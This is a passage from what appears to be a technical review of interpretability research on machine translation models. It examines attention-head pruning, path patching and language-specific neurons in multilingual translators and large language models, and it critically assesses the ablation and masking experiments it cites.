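With 26 of 144 heads, the pruned model was 0.7 points worse than the full one. Pruning removed encoder heads first and was least likely to remove encoder–decoder heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) suggests one reason why so many heads are surplus. In its mathematical model of attention, a network with H heads and F hidden features to detect could lose about H − F heads without much damage, so it needed roughly one head per feature.

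### Zeroing heads in a finished translator

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without further training. Their English–French translator had 16 heads per layer, or 96 for each kind of attention. Zeroing a single encoder head changed BLEU significantly in only 8 of 96 cases, and in half of those the score went up. The largest loss was 0.53 points, from a baseline of 36.05.

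The next experiment kept only the best head in one layer at a time. The score fell little or not at all for most layers, but it fell 13.56 points for the last encoder–decoder layer. *Generating Diverse Translation by Manipulating Multi-Head Attention* (2019) may explain why. It found that at each output word, the heads that attend to the source mostly attend to words likely to be translated next, so each head supplies a candidate. If that holds here too, the heads of this layer share one function, and the decoder needs several of them to choose well.

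Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole model, starting with those they estimated to be least important, and could remove about 20% before quality dropped sharply. Their results differ most clearly from those of Voita and colleagues in the encoder. With 20% of its encoder heads left and no further training, Michel's English–French model scored around 30, about 6 points below the full model. Voita's English–Russian model, which continued training with 21% of its encoder heads, lost 0.15 points. The models also differ in size and language, but the extra training probably accounts for most of the gap.

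### What a network uses and what it can do without

Suppose head A links each verb to its subject, while head B in the next layer only looks at the previous word. Zeroing A in the finished translator produces agreement errors. If training continues without A, B may learn to find the subject, and the errors disappear. Both results are correct, because the network was using A but can learn to do without it. The positional heads that began to track grammar in the pruned subtitle model seem to have changed as B does here.

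*Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) reports an extreme case in which translators were trained with one of three parts frozen at random values: the attention weights, the feed-forward layers or the word vectors. They lost only 1.1–2% of their BLEU score. The parts that could still learn made up for the frozen one, so this result doesn't show that an ordinary translator makes no use of what its attention layers have learned.

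In *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, Wang and Tu (2020) removed whole attention and feed-forward layers, with and without retraining, from the same architecture. A standard translator has 30 such layers, and they tested English–German and English–French. When they zeroed one layer at a time in the trained model, the decoder's feed-forward layers mattered most and its self-attention layers least. Layers close to the input and output mattered more than those in between. The pattern was the same across different random initializations and model sizes.

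Three or four of the least important layers could go together without loss, but removing more did serious harm, even though each was dispensable alone. Wang and Tu then trained new models without the seven least important ones:

| Model | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.56 | 40.75 |
| Without the seven layers, trained from scratch | 27.60 | 40.40 |
| Shorter decoder with as many parameters, trained from scratch | 27.31 | 40.12 |

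So the finished model depended on the group, although a model trained without it did almost as well. Wang and Tu also found more dispensable layers in models trained with more dropout, which fits Lange and colleagues' finding that dropout encourages near-copies.

### Path patching in large language models

For their study of translation in language models, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, took a method from *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), which had applied it to a small two-layer model. They worked mainly with LLaMA2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and with single words in English, Chinese, Russian, German and French. A typical prompt gives the English word *cloud* and asks for the Chinese. A matching counterfactual prompt has the same form but asks for "Nothing" instead of Chinese. Path patching then takes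 four steps:

1. Run the model on the translation prompt and record the activations of all its components.
2. Do the same with the counterfactual prompt.
3. Run the translation prompt again, but give one head the activation it had in the counterfactual run. Hold all other heads at their values from step 1, and let the change reach the output through the residual stream and the feed-forward layers.
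4. Compare the score of the correct word with its original score, and average the relative change over many prompts.

If intervening on a head lowers the score of the Chinese word for *cloud* from 20 to 19.4, the head has an effect of −3%. Zhang and colleagues call a head crucial if the change exceeds 1%, and they found that fewer than 5% of heads were crucial. Most of these were in layers 12 to 20 and in the last two layers. Language pairs with the same source or target language shared over 60% of their crucial heads, and the two directions of one pair shared over 70%. The pattern was similar in LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B.

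Because path patching keeps the other heads fixed, it misses an early head whose output matters only because a later head uses it. This may be one reason why no early heads appeared on the list. To check the list another way, Zhang and colleagues removed heads by replacing their activations with their averages over the counterfactual prompts. Accuracy in translating words from English into Chinese fell considerably as they removed the crucial heads one after another, but stayed within 2% when they removed random heads.

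They sorted the crucial heads into three roles by what the heads attend to when the model is about to produce the translation. Source heads attend to the word to be translated, indicator heads to signals such as the language name or the colon, and positional heads to neighbouring tokens.

Feed-forward layers seem to carry out the next stage of translation. Those before layer 15 had almost no effect on the correct word's score, while later ones changed it by more than 5%, and the last one by 70%. Zhang and colleagues also compared each feed-forward layer's input and output with word vectors from the model's vocabulary. The input resembled the source word most in layers 15 to 25, and the output pointed increasingly toward the target word from layer 15 on. When the model translated *book* from German or Russian into Chinese, the output of layers 16 to 26 was closer to the English word than to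 the word in any other language. The researchers take this as a sign that the model translates through English, but the evidence is correlational, and they did not remove the English component to see whether translation failed.

### Fine-tuning 64 heads

Zhang and colleagues then trained only the crucial heads on translation data and compared this with training the entire model or an equal number of randomly chosen parameters. These are BLEU scores for LLaMA2-7B on full sentences:

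| Direction | Before training | All parameters | Crucial heads | Random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 15.6 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 16.9 |
| German–English | 24.8 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 32.5 |
| Russian–English | 20.2 | 25.8 | 27.8 | 23.7 |
| English–Chinese | 17.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 or 27.6 | 26.4 |
| English–German | 13.0 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 22.7 |
| English–Russian | 12.8 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 15.8 |

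Training more than 64 heads brought no further gain in Chinese–English, and training 64 heads matched or slightly beat full training in most directions. The English–Chinese result is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report two different scores for the same setting, and the lower one is well below the score for full training. Full training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 45.9 to 42.6 or 40.2, while training the crucial heads left it at about 46.

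The experiment is weaker evidence about where translation takes place than it appears. Fine-tuning random components gained 9.7 points in English–German, almost two thirds of the gain from full training, and preserved general knowledge just as well. Like pruning with continued training, fine-tuning shows what a set of components can learn to do. The crucial heads learned more than the random components, so the ranking is informative, but training components in many parts of the model could evidently improve its translation.

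### Separate heads for language and for meaning

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked at whole sentences and came closer to a test of selective damage. They gave a model five example translations without any instruction, followed by a new sentence. They then corrupted the examples by replacing the translations either with correct ones in other languages, which hides the target language, or with unrelated sentences in the right language, which hides that the task is translation. For each head, they inserted its average activation from intact prompts into the corrupted run and measured how far the probability of the correct next token recovered. Language heads are those that help after the first kind of corruption, and translation heads are those that help after the second.

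Across 20 directions between English and ten other languages, only 5 to 10 heads stood out. In Gemma-3-12B, which has 1,024 heads, the top 5% of each list is 51 heads, and about 12 heads were on both lists (a Jaccard index of 0.13). Two random lists of that length would share two or three, so the groups are mostly separate but overlap more than expected by chance.

Lasnier and colleagues then zeroed each group while the model followed an ordinary instruction to translate:

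| Heads zeroed | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapses, and the output switches between languages | Quality falls gradually, and the output stays in English |
| Translation heads | Quality falls gradually, with repetition of the source and poor translations | Quality collapses, and the output stays in English |

Removing 1% of the heads did substantial damage, and removing random heads did much less. Translation fails in different ways depending on which of the two groups is removed, so this is some of the best evidence for specialised parts in a translating model. But whether the language heads are necessary depends on the translation direction. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to English and needs the language heads mainly to override that default.

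They also applied their method to LLaMA2-7B for English–Chinese. Four of the five heads that Zhang and colleagues had ranked most important were language heads. This makes sense because the counterfactual prompts kept the source word and removed the target language. But the head that Zhang and colleagues had ranked first, head 8 in layer 31, had an effect near zero in the new test. So which heads count as crucial depends partly on what the comparison prompt leaves out.

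### Why removing one head often changes little

Removing a head can do little damage even when the model uses it, because other components compensate in the same run, without retraining. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for individual heads in several model families. The compensation was incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes overshot.

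Suppose the intact model gives the correct word a score of 10, and one head contributes 3 of that. If later components make up for half of the loss when the head is removed, the score falls only to 8.5, and the ablation measures only half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms that compensate in this way. The final normalisation step rescales the whole vector, which can enlarge what is left after a head's output is removed. A small number of feed-forward neurons also contribute. Late feed-forward layers tend to lower the score of the most likely word, and they may lower it less when removing a head has already reduced it. Path patching blocks compensation by other heads but not by either of these mechanisms.

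This kind of compensation doesn't require a second head with the same specialism, so a small loss from removing one head is poor evidence that the head had no function. Some of the 88 encoder heads whose removal had no significant effect in the English–French translator may therefore have been useful.

### Are specialised heads modules?

A single head is a separate component of the network, but it rarely meets the functional definition of a module, which requires that removing it harms one function and little else. Removing a head usually causes no measurable harm. Researchers also label a head's function mainly by where it attends, which can be misleading. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, studied 50 kinds of ambiguity that a translator can resolve only from context, across four models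 and four language directions. How much attention a head paid to the relevant words did not necessarily relate to how well the model did, which they attribute to redundant heads. They also found general-purpose heads that improved the results when attending to several different relations.

Small sets of heads are better candidates for modules. Gemma-3-12B has few language heads, they are largely the same across translation directions, and removing them causes a recognisable kind of failure. But Lasnier and colleagues did not report whether removing them also harms other abilities, such as answering a question in French. Li and Subramani's experiments give reason to expect that it does, because the attention heads and whole feed-forward layers that mattered for one task mattered nearly as much for others.

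*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) tested a second ability, telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Ablating the ten heads that most helped translation in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B made both models worse at this in all eight languages tested, while ablating the ten heads that most hindered translation made them better. The consistent direction of these effects suggests that the models use these heads for more than translation, but removing random heads from the same layers had about as large an effect as removing the ten helpful ones.

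## Language-specific neurons in multilingual translators

Many translation systems cover dozens of languages with a single encoder and a single decoder. A tag in the input specifies the output language. The design does not reserve feed-forward neurons for particular languages, so any specialisation by language develops during training.

### Interference between languages

Sharing one model between languages can improve translation for some language pairs and worsen it for others. In *Neuron Specialization*, Tan, Wu and Monz (2024) compared a Transformer trained on 30 languages with separate models for single language pairs. English–Gujarati, which had only 100,000 training sentence pairs, rose from 12.8 BLEU with its own model to 26.7 with the shared one. English–German, which had 5 million, fell from 36.3 to 31.6. The gain comes from transfer, where material in one language helps the model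 with another. Researchers attribute the loss to interference, where the languages pull the shared weights in different directions.

Suppose training on French sentences would raise a certain weight by 0.3 and training on Chinese sentences would lower it by 0.2. Training on both raises it by 0.1, which is too little for French and in the wrong direction for Chinese. But if the weight feeds a neuron that is active only for French, Chinese sentences don't change it. With the common activation function ReLU, which turns negative values into 0, an inactive neuron adds nothing to the output, so training does not adjust its weights. A network can therefore reduce interference between languages by using partly different neurons for each.

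### Subnetworks found by fine-tuning

An early attempt to find such a division worked with single weights instead of neurons. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language Specific Sub-network for Multilingual Machine Translation*, call their method LaSS. It has four steps:

1. Train one model on all translation directions.
2. For each direction, continue training a copy of the model on that direction alone. The weights it needs should grow, and the others should shrink.
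3. Discard the smallest weights in the copy (70% for a small data set, 30% for a large one). The rest form the direction's subnetwork.
4. Return to the original model and train it further on all directions, but use and update only the matching subnetwork for each sentence.

Giving each translation direction its own subnetwork raised BLEU by an average of 1.2 points in a standard-sized Transformer and 0.6 in a larger one, across 36 directions between English and 18 other languages. Random subnetworks lowered BLEU by 2.4 and 1.6 points, respectively. Related languages such as Spanish and Italian shared more of their subnetworks than unrelated ones when both were target languages or both were source languages. English–Dutch did not necessarily share more with Dutch–English than with English–German, so the subnetworks seem to be specific to translation directions rather than languages.

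Lin and colleagues also swapped parts of subnetworks. To translate from French to Chinese, a pair the model had never seen, they combined the encoder half of the French–English subnetwork with the decoder half of the English–Chinese one, which scored 32.0 BLEU. Replacing the French encoder half with the Spanish one lowered the score to 30.9, and replacing the Chinese decoder half with the Spanish one lowered it to 7.1. The decoder halves were thus specific to the output language, and the encoder halves were nearly interchangeable. This comes close to a test of selective damage, but each subnetwork had been trained on its own direction in the fourth step, before this test, so the result doesn't show that the original model was already divided.

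Tan and colleagues raise a related objection to the second step, that the subnetwork may be an artefact of fine-tuning. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning with different random seeds produced different subnetworks and unstable performance. Redundant weights might explain this. If two weights do the same job for French, fine-tuning may enlarge either one, and pruning then assigns that one to French and discards the other.

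### Selecting neurons by how often they are active

Tan and his co-authors therefore looked for a division without changing the model. Their neurons are feed-forward neurons after ReLU, which are active if their value is above 0. For each translation direction, they ran the model on validation sentences and counted the sentences in which each neuron was active on at least one token. They then took the neurons with the highest counts until the selected set S satisfied

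Σ (counts of neurons in S) ≥ k · Σ (counts of all neurons in the layer)

with k = 95%. To compare two translation directions, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one of them. This is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(S₁, S₂) = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

Suppose a layer has six neurons, and each direction has 100 validation sentences:

| Direction | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 | Selected |
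|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 100 | 90 | 80 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| English–Italian | 100 | 85 | 70 | 5 | 35 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| English–Hindi | 100 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 1, 4, 5, 6 |

Each row adds up to 300, so a set must reach 285. For Spanish, the top three neurons add up to 270, and the fourth brings the total to 290. Spanish and Italian together use five neurons and share three of them, an IoU of 60%. Spanish and Hindi together use six and share two, an IoU of 33%.

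The sets selected by Tan and his co-authors contain the neurons that a translation direction uses, whether or not other directions use them too. Neuron 1 is active in every sentence of every direction and belongs to all three sets. Neuron 4 counts as a Hindi neuron although it is active in only a tenth of the Hindi sentences and more often in Spanish. Tan and his co-authors call the selected neurons specialised, but that term is too strong, because language neurons would have to be much more active for one language than for others.

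Counting activity by sentence also overstates how often neurons are active. A neuron with an independent 10% chance of being active on each token will be active at least once in 93% of 25-token sentences. The method also ignores how strongly a neuron is active.

### Overlap across 30 languages

Tan and colleagues applied this to a model with six encoder and six decoder layers, each with 4,096 feed-forward neurons. The model was trained on 61 million sentence pairs to translate between English and 30 other languages from five groups: Germanic, Romance, Slavic, Indo-Aryan and Afro-Asiatic.

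In the first decoder layer, target languages from the same group shared more neurons than languages from different groups. This held for Arabic and Hebrew, which use different scripts. Maltese, an Afro-Asiatic language, overlapped strongly with the Romance languages, from which it has borrowed much of its vocabulary. A clustering algorithm given only these overlaps produced a family tree similar to the one linguists draw.

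The overlap between all directions rose from layer to layer in the encoder and fell in the decoder. The researchers take this as a sign that the encoder gradually turns different languages into a common representation, which the decoder turns back into separate languages.

The size of the sets could produce part of this pattern. If two random sets each contain a share p of a layer's neurons, their expected IoU is about p / (2 − p), which is 33% when p is 50% and 54% when p is 70%. The same study reports that the selected sets grow through the encoder and shrink through the decoder, so the overlap would rise and then fall even if each direction's neurons were chosen at random. Tan and his co-authors don't correct for this, unlike Gurnee and colleagues, who compared universal neurons with a random baseline.

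Set size is a much less likely explanation for the language groups, since it wouldn't make Maltese resemble Italian. But the evidence is correlational. The researchers fed the decoder the reference translations instead of letting it write its own, so a decoder neuron may be active for Spanish simply because it responds to Spanish words in the text so far. Spanish and Italian have many similar words, so such a neuron would often respond to both.

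### Training with a mask for each direction

The next experiment made the division permanent. Tan and colleagues gave each feed-forward layer a mask m for every translation direction, with a 1 for each selected neuron and a 0 for each of the others:

output = σ(H (m ⊙ W₁)) W₂

H is the layer's input, W₁ and W₂ are the matrices that expand and compress it, and σ is the activation function. The symbol ⊙ means that m switches off all weights leading into any neuron outside the direction's set, which in effect zeroes that neuron. They then continued training on the same data and kept the masks on during translation. All directions still shared the attention layers.

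They first tried this on a small data set with eight languages and 89,000 to 169,000 sentence pairs for each. BLEU rose by an average of 0.3 points for translation out of English and 1.7 for translation into English. In their own run of LaSS, BLEU changed by −0.2 out of English and +1.2 into English. Further training without masks changed it by −0.1 and +0.2.

The advantage over LaSS is small compared with the differences between runs. With another random seed, the masks gained 0.6 points out of English and 1.2 into English, and the into-English gain was the same as that of LaSS. The relative size of the into-English gain is also uncertain. The published paper gives the unmasked model an average of 11.2 BLEU in these directions, while the earlier preprint by Tan and colleagues gives 24.7, yet each of the eight languages has an identical gain in both versions.

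The comparison with LaSS also depends on a reproduction. Lin and colleagues reported gains of 0.6 to 2.1 points for these eight languages. Tan and his co-authors could not match the original results with the official code and recommended settings, and they note that another group's reproduction gained only about 0.6 points. Tan's group evaluated on a different test set, which may account for some of the gap.

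The results from the large data set are more stable. These are the average changes from the 27.7 BLEU of the unmasked model:

| Method | Out of English | Into English | 5 million pairs | 1 million pairs | 100,000 pairs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training, no masks | +0.2 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Masks from activation counts | +1.5 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
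| Random masks | +0.5 | −0.9 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| LaSS | +1.3 | −0.3 | +1.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Separate small layers for each language pair (87% more parameters) | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.8 |

The average gain was 1.2 or 1.3 points with each of three random seeds, and the improvement was statistically significant in 59 of the 60 directions. LaSS did almost as well as the activation masks where data were plentiful but made translation worse where data were scarce. Finding its subnetworks took 33 hours on four graphics processors, compared with five minutes for counting activations.

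To see whether the gain came from less interference, the researchers returned to the models for single language pairs, for five languages with 5 million sentence pairs and five with 100,000. The table shows the average difference in BLEU from those separate models:

| Shared model | Out of English, 5 million | Out of English, 100,000 | Into English, 5 million | Into English, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
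| Without masks | −3.7 | +8.2 | −1.1 | +13.3 |
| With masks | −1.9 | +9.8 | +0.3 | +14.5 |

The masks removed about half of the loss when translating out of English and all of it when translating into English, and the languages with little data kept their advantage.

Masks from different directions also worked together. For pairs the model had never seen, such as Hindi–Swedish, the researchers combined the encoder mask for Hindi–English with the decoder mask for English–Swedish. Scores improved for 847 of the 870 such combinations, and the average gain across all 870 was 3.1 BLEU points. Most scores remained poor, but the number of directions with at least 10 BLEU rose from 2 to 95.

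### What random masks and smaller models reveal

The random masks are the most important control in this experiment, because they test whether any division of the neurons would have helped. Averaged over all directions, random masks did not help. But when translating out of English, they gained 0.5 points, a third of the gain from the chosen masks, and for languages with 5 million pairs they gained 0.9 points, compared with 1.8 for the chosen masks. Some of the benefit seems to come from giving each target language its own group of neurons, whichever neurons they are, which further training can then adapt to that language.

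The random masks are also a weaker control than they look. The chosen masks remove the neurons that are least active for a direction, which the model hardly uses there, while the random masks remove 30% of the weights regardless of how active the neurons are. So the chosen masks could perform better because they do less damage, even if the neurons they keep are not specific to any language. Two other controls would separate these explanations. One is a single mask for all directions that removes the neurons least active overall. The other is a swap, as in LaSS, in which Hindi receives the Spanish mask.

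On the small data set, the masks may have helped by making the model smaller. Tan and colleagues found that a Transformer with half the layers translated into English 1.2 points better than the full one, probably because the full model had overfitted its few training sentences. That is most of the 1.7 points gained by masking. But masks also improved the smaller model by 1.8 points, so model size can't be the whole explanation. On the large data set, wider and deeper models did better, so overfitting is a less plausible reason for the gain there.

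Masked training shows that a model can work with the division and improve. It doesn't show that the original model depended on the division, because the network continued training, as it did when Voita and colleagues pruned heads. Tan and his co-authors did not remove one language's neurons from the original model and measure the effect on the other languages. Such a test would have to exclude from removal the neurons that all translation directions use. If the remaining neurons form modules for languages or groups of languages, removing the Spanish ones should harm translation into Spanish most, Italian somewhat less and Hindi hardly at all, and should do more harm than removing the same number of random neurons.

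### Language preferences in the output weights

Neurons can be assigned to languages by their activity or by the words they promote. Ruiz Wilson (2024), in *Analysis of Neurons in a Transformer Neural Machine Translation Model*, took the second approach with the smallest version of NLLB-200, Meta's family of translation models for about 200 languages. He studied the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in the last decoder layer, where a neuron's effect is easy to read. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns vectors into vocabulary scores gives one number for each token. When the neuron is active, it raises the scores of tokens with positive numbers and lowers the scores of those with negative numbers.

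He listed the tokens that each neuron most strongly promoted and suppressed, and estimated which languages they came from. His first attempt linked almost every neuron to English, because 31% of the tokens in his data were English. He corrected this by treating all 108 languages as equally likely beforehand. He then looked for neurons whose tokens were concentrated in a few languages.

The most concentrated neuron favours Bantu languages. Neuron 2949 suppresses tokens of Bosnian and of Serbian in Cyrillic script. Neuron 2088 is associated with both written forms of Norwegian and with Slovenian, Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian in Latin script, a combination that does not correspond to any language family. Neuron 2865 suppresses punctuation marks, so it has no clear language.

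These are preferences in the weights, and Ruiz Wilson did not intervene on any neuron. The weights show what a neuron would do if it were active, but not how often it is active or whether the translation would change without it. They still make the case for specialisation a little stronger, because the weights and the activation counts both point to groups of related languages, although in different models. This agreement was not guaranteed, since Lange and colleagues found that neurons that respond to similar inputs often have different effects on the output.

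### Interventions on encoder-decoder models

The largest NLLB-200 model, with 54.5 billion parameters, is a mixture of experts, in which many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, replace a single feed-forward layer and the model sends each token to only a few of them. *Memory-efficient NLLB-200* (2022) removed 80% of the experts without further training and with a negligible loss of translation quality. It also reports that some experts are specific to particular languages. Because there was no retraining, the pruning result is direct evidence that the model did not need most of its experts, but it does not show how selective the language-specific ones are.

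In *Revisiting Modality Invariance in a Multilingual Speech-Text Model via Neuron-Level Analysis*, Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026) tried to make a multilingual encoder-decoder model switch languages. The model, SeamlessM4T v2, can translate speech or text, but in these tests it only transcribed speech or repeated text in the same language. A neuron here can be a single entry in the activations of any attention or feed-forward component. The researchers ranked neurons by how well their activity identified a language at the first, sixth or eleventh step of generating the output. They then held the top neurons for one language at median values while the model worked on another.

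The measure was how much of the output appeared in the other language's script. These are the results for German input with the neurons for Chinese, in percent:

| Neurons identified at | Transcribing speech | Repeating text |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 6 | 75 | 17 |
| Step 11 | 86 | 32 |

Random neurons and neurons from the middle of the ranking had no effect. The clear contrast with these controls shows that the top neurons can control the output language. The output also kept much of its meaning, but it often collapsed into repetition. In a manual check of interventions between German and Chinese, only half of the transcriptions made with the neurons from steps 6 and 11 avoided this problem, compared with 90% for the controls.

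This experiment is a case of shifting, and Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking does not establish that the neurons are necessary. The results also make a fixed language module less likely in this model. At the first step, the neurons that best identified the language were mainly in self-attention, and by the eleventh they were mainly in the attention to the encoder's output. Only 5–7% of the top neurons were the same for speech and text. Ablating the neurons found at one step, or with one kind of input, might therefore miss most of those that matter at other steps or with other kinds of input.

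Researchers have tested whether language-specific neurons are necessary in general-purpose language models, but not in these translators. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) reports that switching off one language's neurons mainly harmed the model's performance in that language. *CRANE* (2026) cautions that switching off neurons that are selectively active for one language may not have this effect.

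## Language neurons in large language models

Unlike the multilingual translators, a large language model usually has no language tag, so it must infer from the prompt which language to write in. Researchers have looked for the neurons that control this choice among the language neurons, which are much more active for one language than for others. In this section, "neuron" means a feed-forward neuron. In gated layers, most researchers measure its activation as the value of the activated branch alone.

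### An entropy score for language preference

Most of this work starts from a score called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. To compute it, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran models on 100 million Wikipedia tokens in each of seven languages. For every neuron, they measured pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which its value was above 0. They then scaled these shares to add up to 1 and took the entropy:

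p′ₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

LAPE = − Σₖ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

The entropy is low if the activity is concentrated in one or two languages and high if it is spread evenly. Here are four neurons and three languages:

| Neuron | French | Spanish | Chinese | Scaled shares | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 3% | 3% | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.37 |
| B | 60% | 54% | 6% | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.86 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
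| D | 0.6% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.37 |

Neuron D gets the same score as A although it is almost never active. Tang and colleagues therefore kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and assigned a neuron to a language only if its share for that language passed a threshold. In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the threshold was 51.5% and there were about 23,000 language neurons. Only 836 were for English, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, perhaps because English dominates the training data.

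Most of these neurons were in the first and last few layers, but in newer models they are mainly in the later layers. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues found this in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and two Aya models (*Language Arithmetics*, 2025), and *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports it for instruction-tuned models.

Other methods treat each neuron as a classifier. *Steering into New Embedding Spaces* (2025) ranks neurons by how well their activity separates sentences in the target language from sentences in other languages. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) selects neurons from the top and bottom of such a ranking, including 1,000 that tend to take negative values when the text is in another language.

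### The first ablations

Tang and colleagues set each language's neurons to 0 and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity rose mainly for the language whose neurons were missing. They also had GPT-4 rate the 70B model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. These are the ratings for four of the languages:

| Neurons set to 0 | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
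|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Performance in each language falls most when the model loses that language's own neurons, and removing random neurons makes little difference. But performance in French is almost as low without the Spanish neurons (2.57) as without the French ones (2.50). In answers of this kind, the French and Spanish neurons look more like one group for Romance languages.

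In one example, the model without its Chinese neurons was asked in simplified Chinese to describe the summit of Everest. It still described the summit, but in a mixture of traditional Chinese characters and English. In 2024 Tang and colleagues concluded that a model's proficiency in a language depends mostly on a small set of neurons, but the same answer would be expected if those neurons only helped the model write the language.

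### Preference without necessity

A neuron can be much more active for Vietnamese than for other languages without being necessary for Vietnamese. In *CRANE*, Le and Li therefore selected neurons by their contribution to the output instead of their activity. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Voita and colleagues had used to score attention heads, to compute each neuron's relevance on many texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They then computed the kurtosis of these values R for each language:

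kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few texts account for most of a neuron's relevance. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 on one text in 100 and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis is 98, and if it has a relevance of 1 on half the texts, its kurtosis is 1. Le and Li selected neurons whose kurtosis was high for one language and low for the others. It is not obvious that this picks out necessary neurons, since a neuron that matters for a few texts could be dispensable for most. They treat the selection only as a list of candidates, which an ablation then has to confirm.

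They set the candidate neurons to 0 in LLaMA2-7B and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language. They measured selectivity by combining the drop D on the target language, the largest drop W on any other language, and the intact model's score S on the target language.

precision = D / (D + W)

recall = D / S

LangSpec-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The controls were an equal number of random neurons and neurons chosen by LAPE.

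| Neurons set to 0 | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 | – |
| CRANE, English | 0.348 | 0.280 | 0.281 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.437 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.08 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 | 0.47 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.455 | 0.338 | 0.383 | 0.00 |
| Random, Vietnamese control | 0.449 | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.06 |
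| Random, Chinese control | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.360 | 0.15 |

Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 0.149 and the English score by 0.106. This gives a precision of 0.58, a recall of 0.40 and a LangSpec-F1 of 0.47. Removing any of the three LAPE groups lowered no score by more than 0.012. Removing the Chinese neurons found by the new method harmed Chinese less than removing random neurons did, and harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese.

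Guessing on a four-choice test scores 0.25 on average. In Vietnamese, the intact model scored only 0.122 above that level, and without the Vietnamese neurons it scored slightly below it. The ablation therefore removed all of the little ability the model had shown on this test. Raw drops in accuracy are also hard to compare between languages, because English had further to fall, so the next table shows the share of the accuracy above 0.25 that each ablation removed. The last row comes from a second experiment, in which Le and Li took the Vietnamese neurons found in the base model and ablated them in its chat version.

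| Neurons set to 0 | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE, English | 53% | 69% | 75% |
| CRANE, Chinese | 10% | 16% | 31% |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 51% | 67% | All |
| CRANE, Vietnamese, in the chat model | 13% | 22% | 77% |

Measured this way, ablating the English neurons harmed Vietnamese more than English. It also harmed English and Chinese about as much as ablating the Vietnamese neurons did, so in the base model both groups seem to contain many neurons that all three languages need. The best evidence for a selective group comes from the chat model, where Vietnamese lost about three quarters of its margin and English about an eighth, though that experiment had no random control.

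It is unclear why ablating the LAPE neurons had so little effect here when Tang and colleagues had found clear effects, including in the 7B model. Part of the reason may be that a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so neurons that help to write Chinese words would hardly matter. But Le and Li also had a language model grade open-ended answers, and the average grade for Chinese rose from 2.37 to 2.67 out of 10 after they ablated the LAPE neurons for Chinese.

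### Comparing whole distributions

LAPE records only whether a neuron's value is above 0. Suppose a neuron's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for French, between 0.25 and 1.25 for Spanish, and between 2 and 3 for English. These values separate English from the other two languages perfectly, but because they are always above 0, LAPE gives the neuron the highest possible entropy and discards it. LAPE also misses neurons that respond to a language with negative values, which the activation functions of recent models allow.

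*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distributions instead. For each neuron and each pair of languages, it computes the area that the two distributions share:

overlap(k, k′) = ∫ min( pₖ(v), pₖ′(v) ) dv

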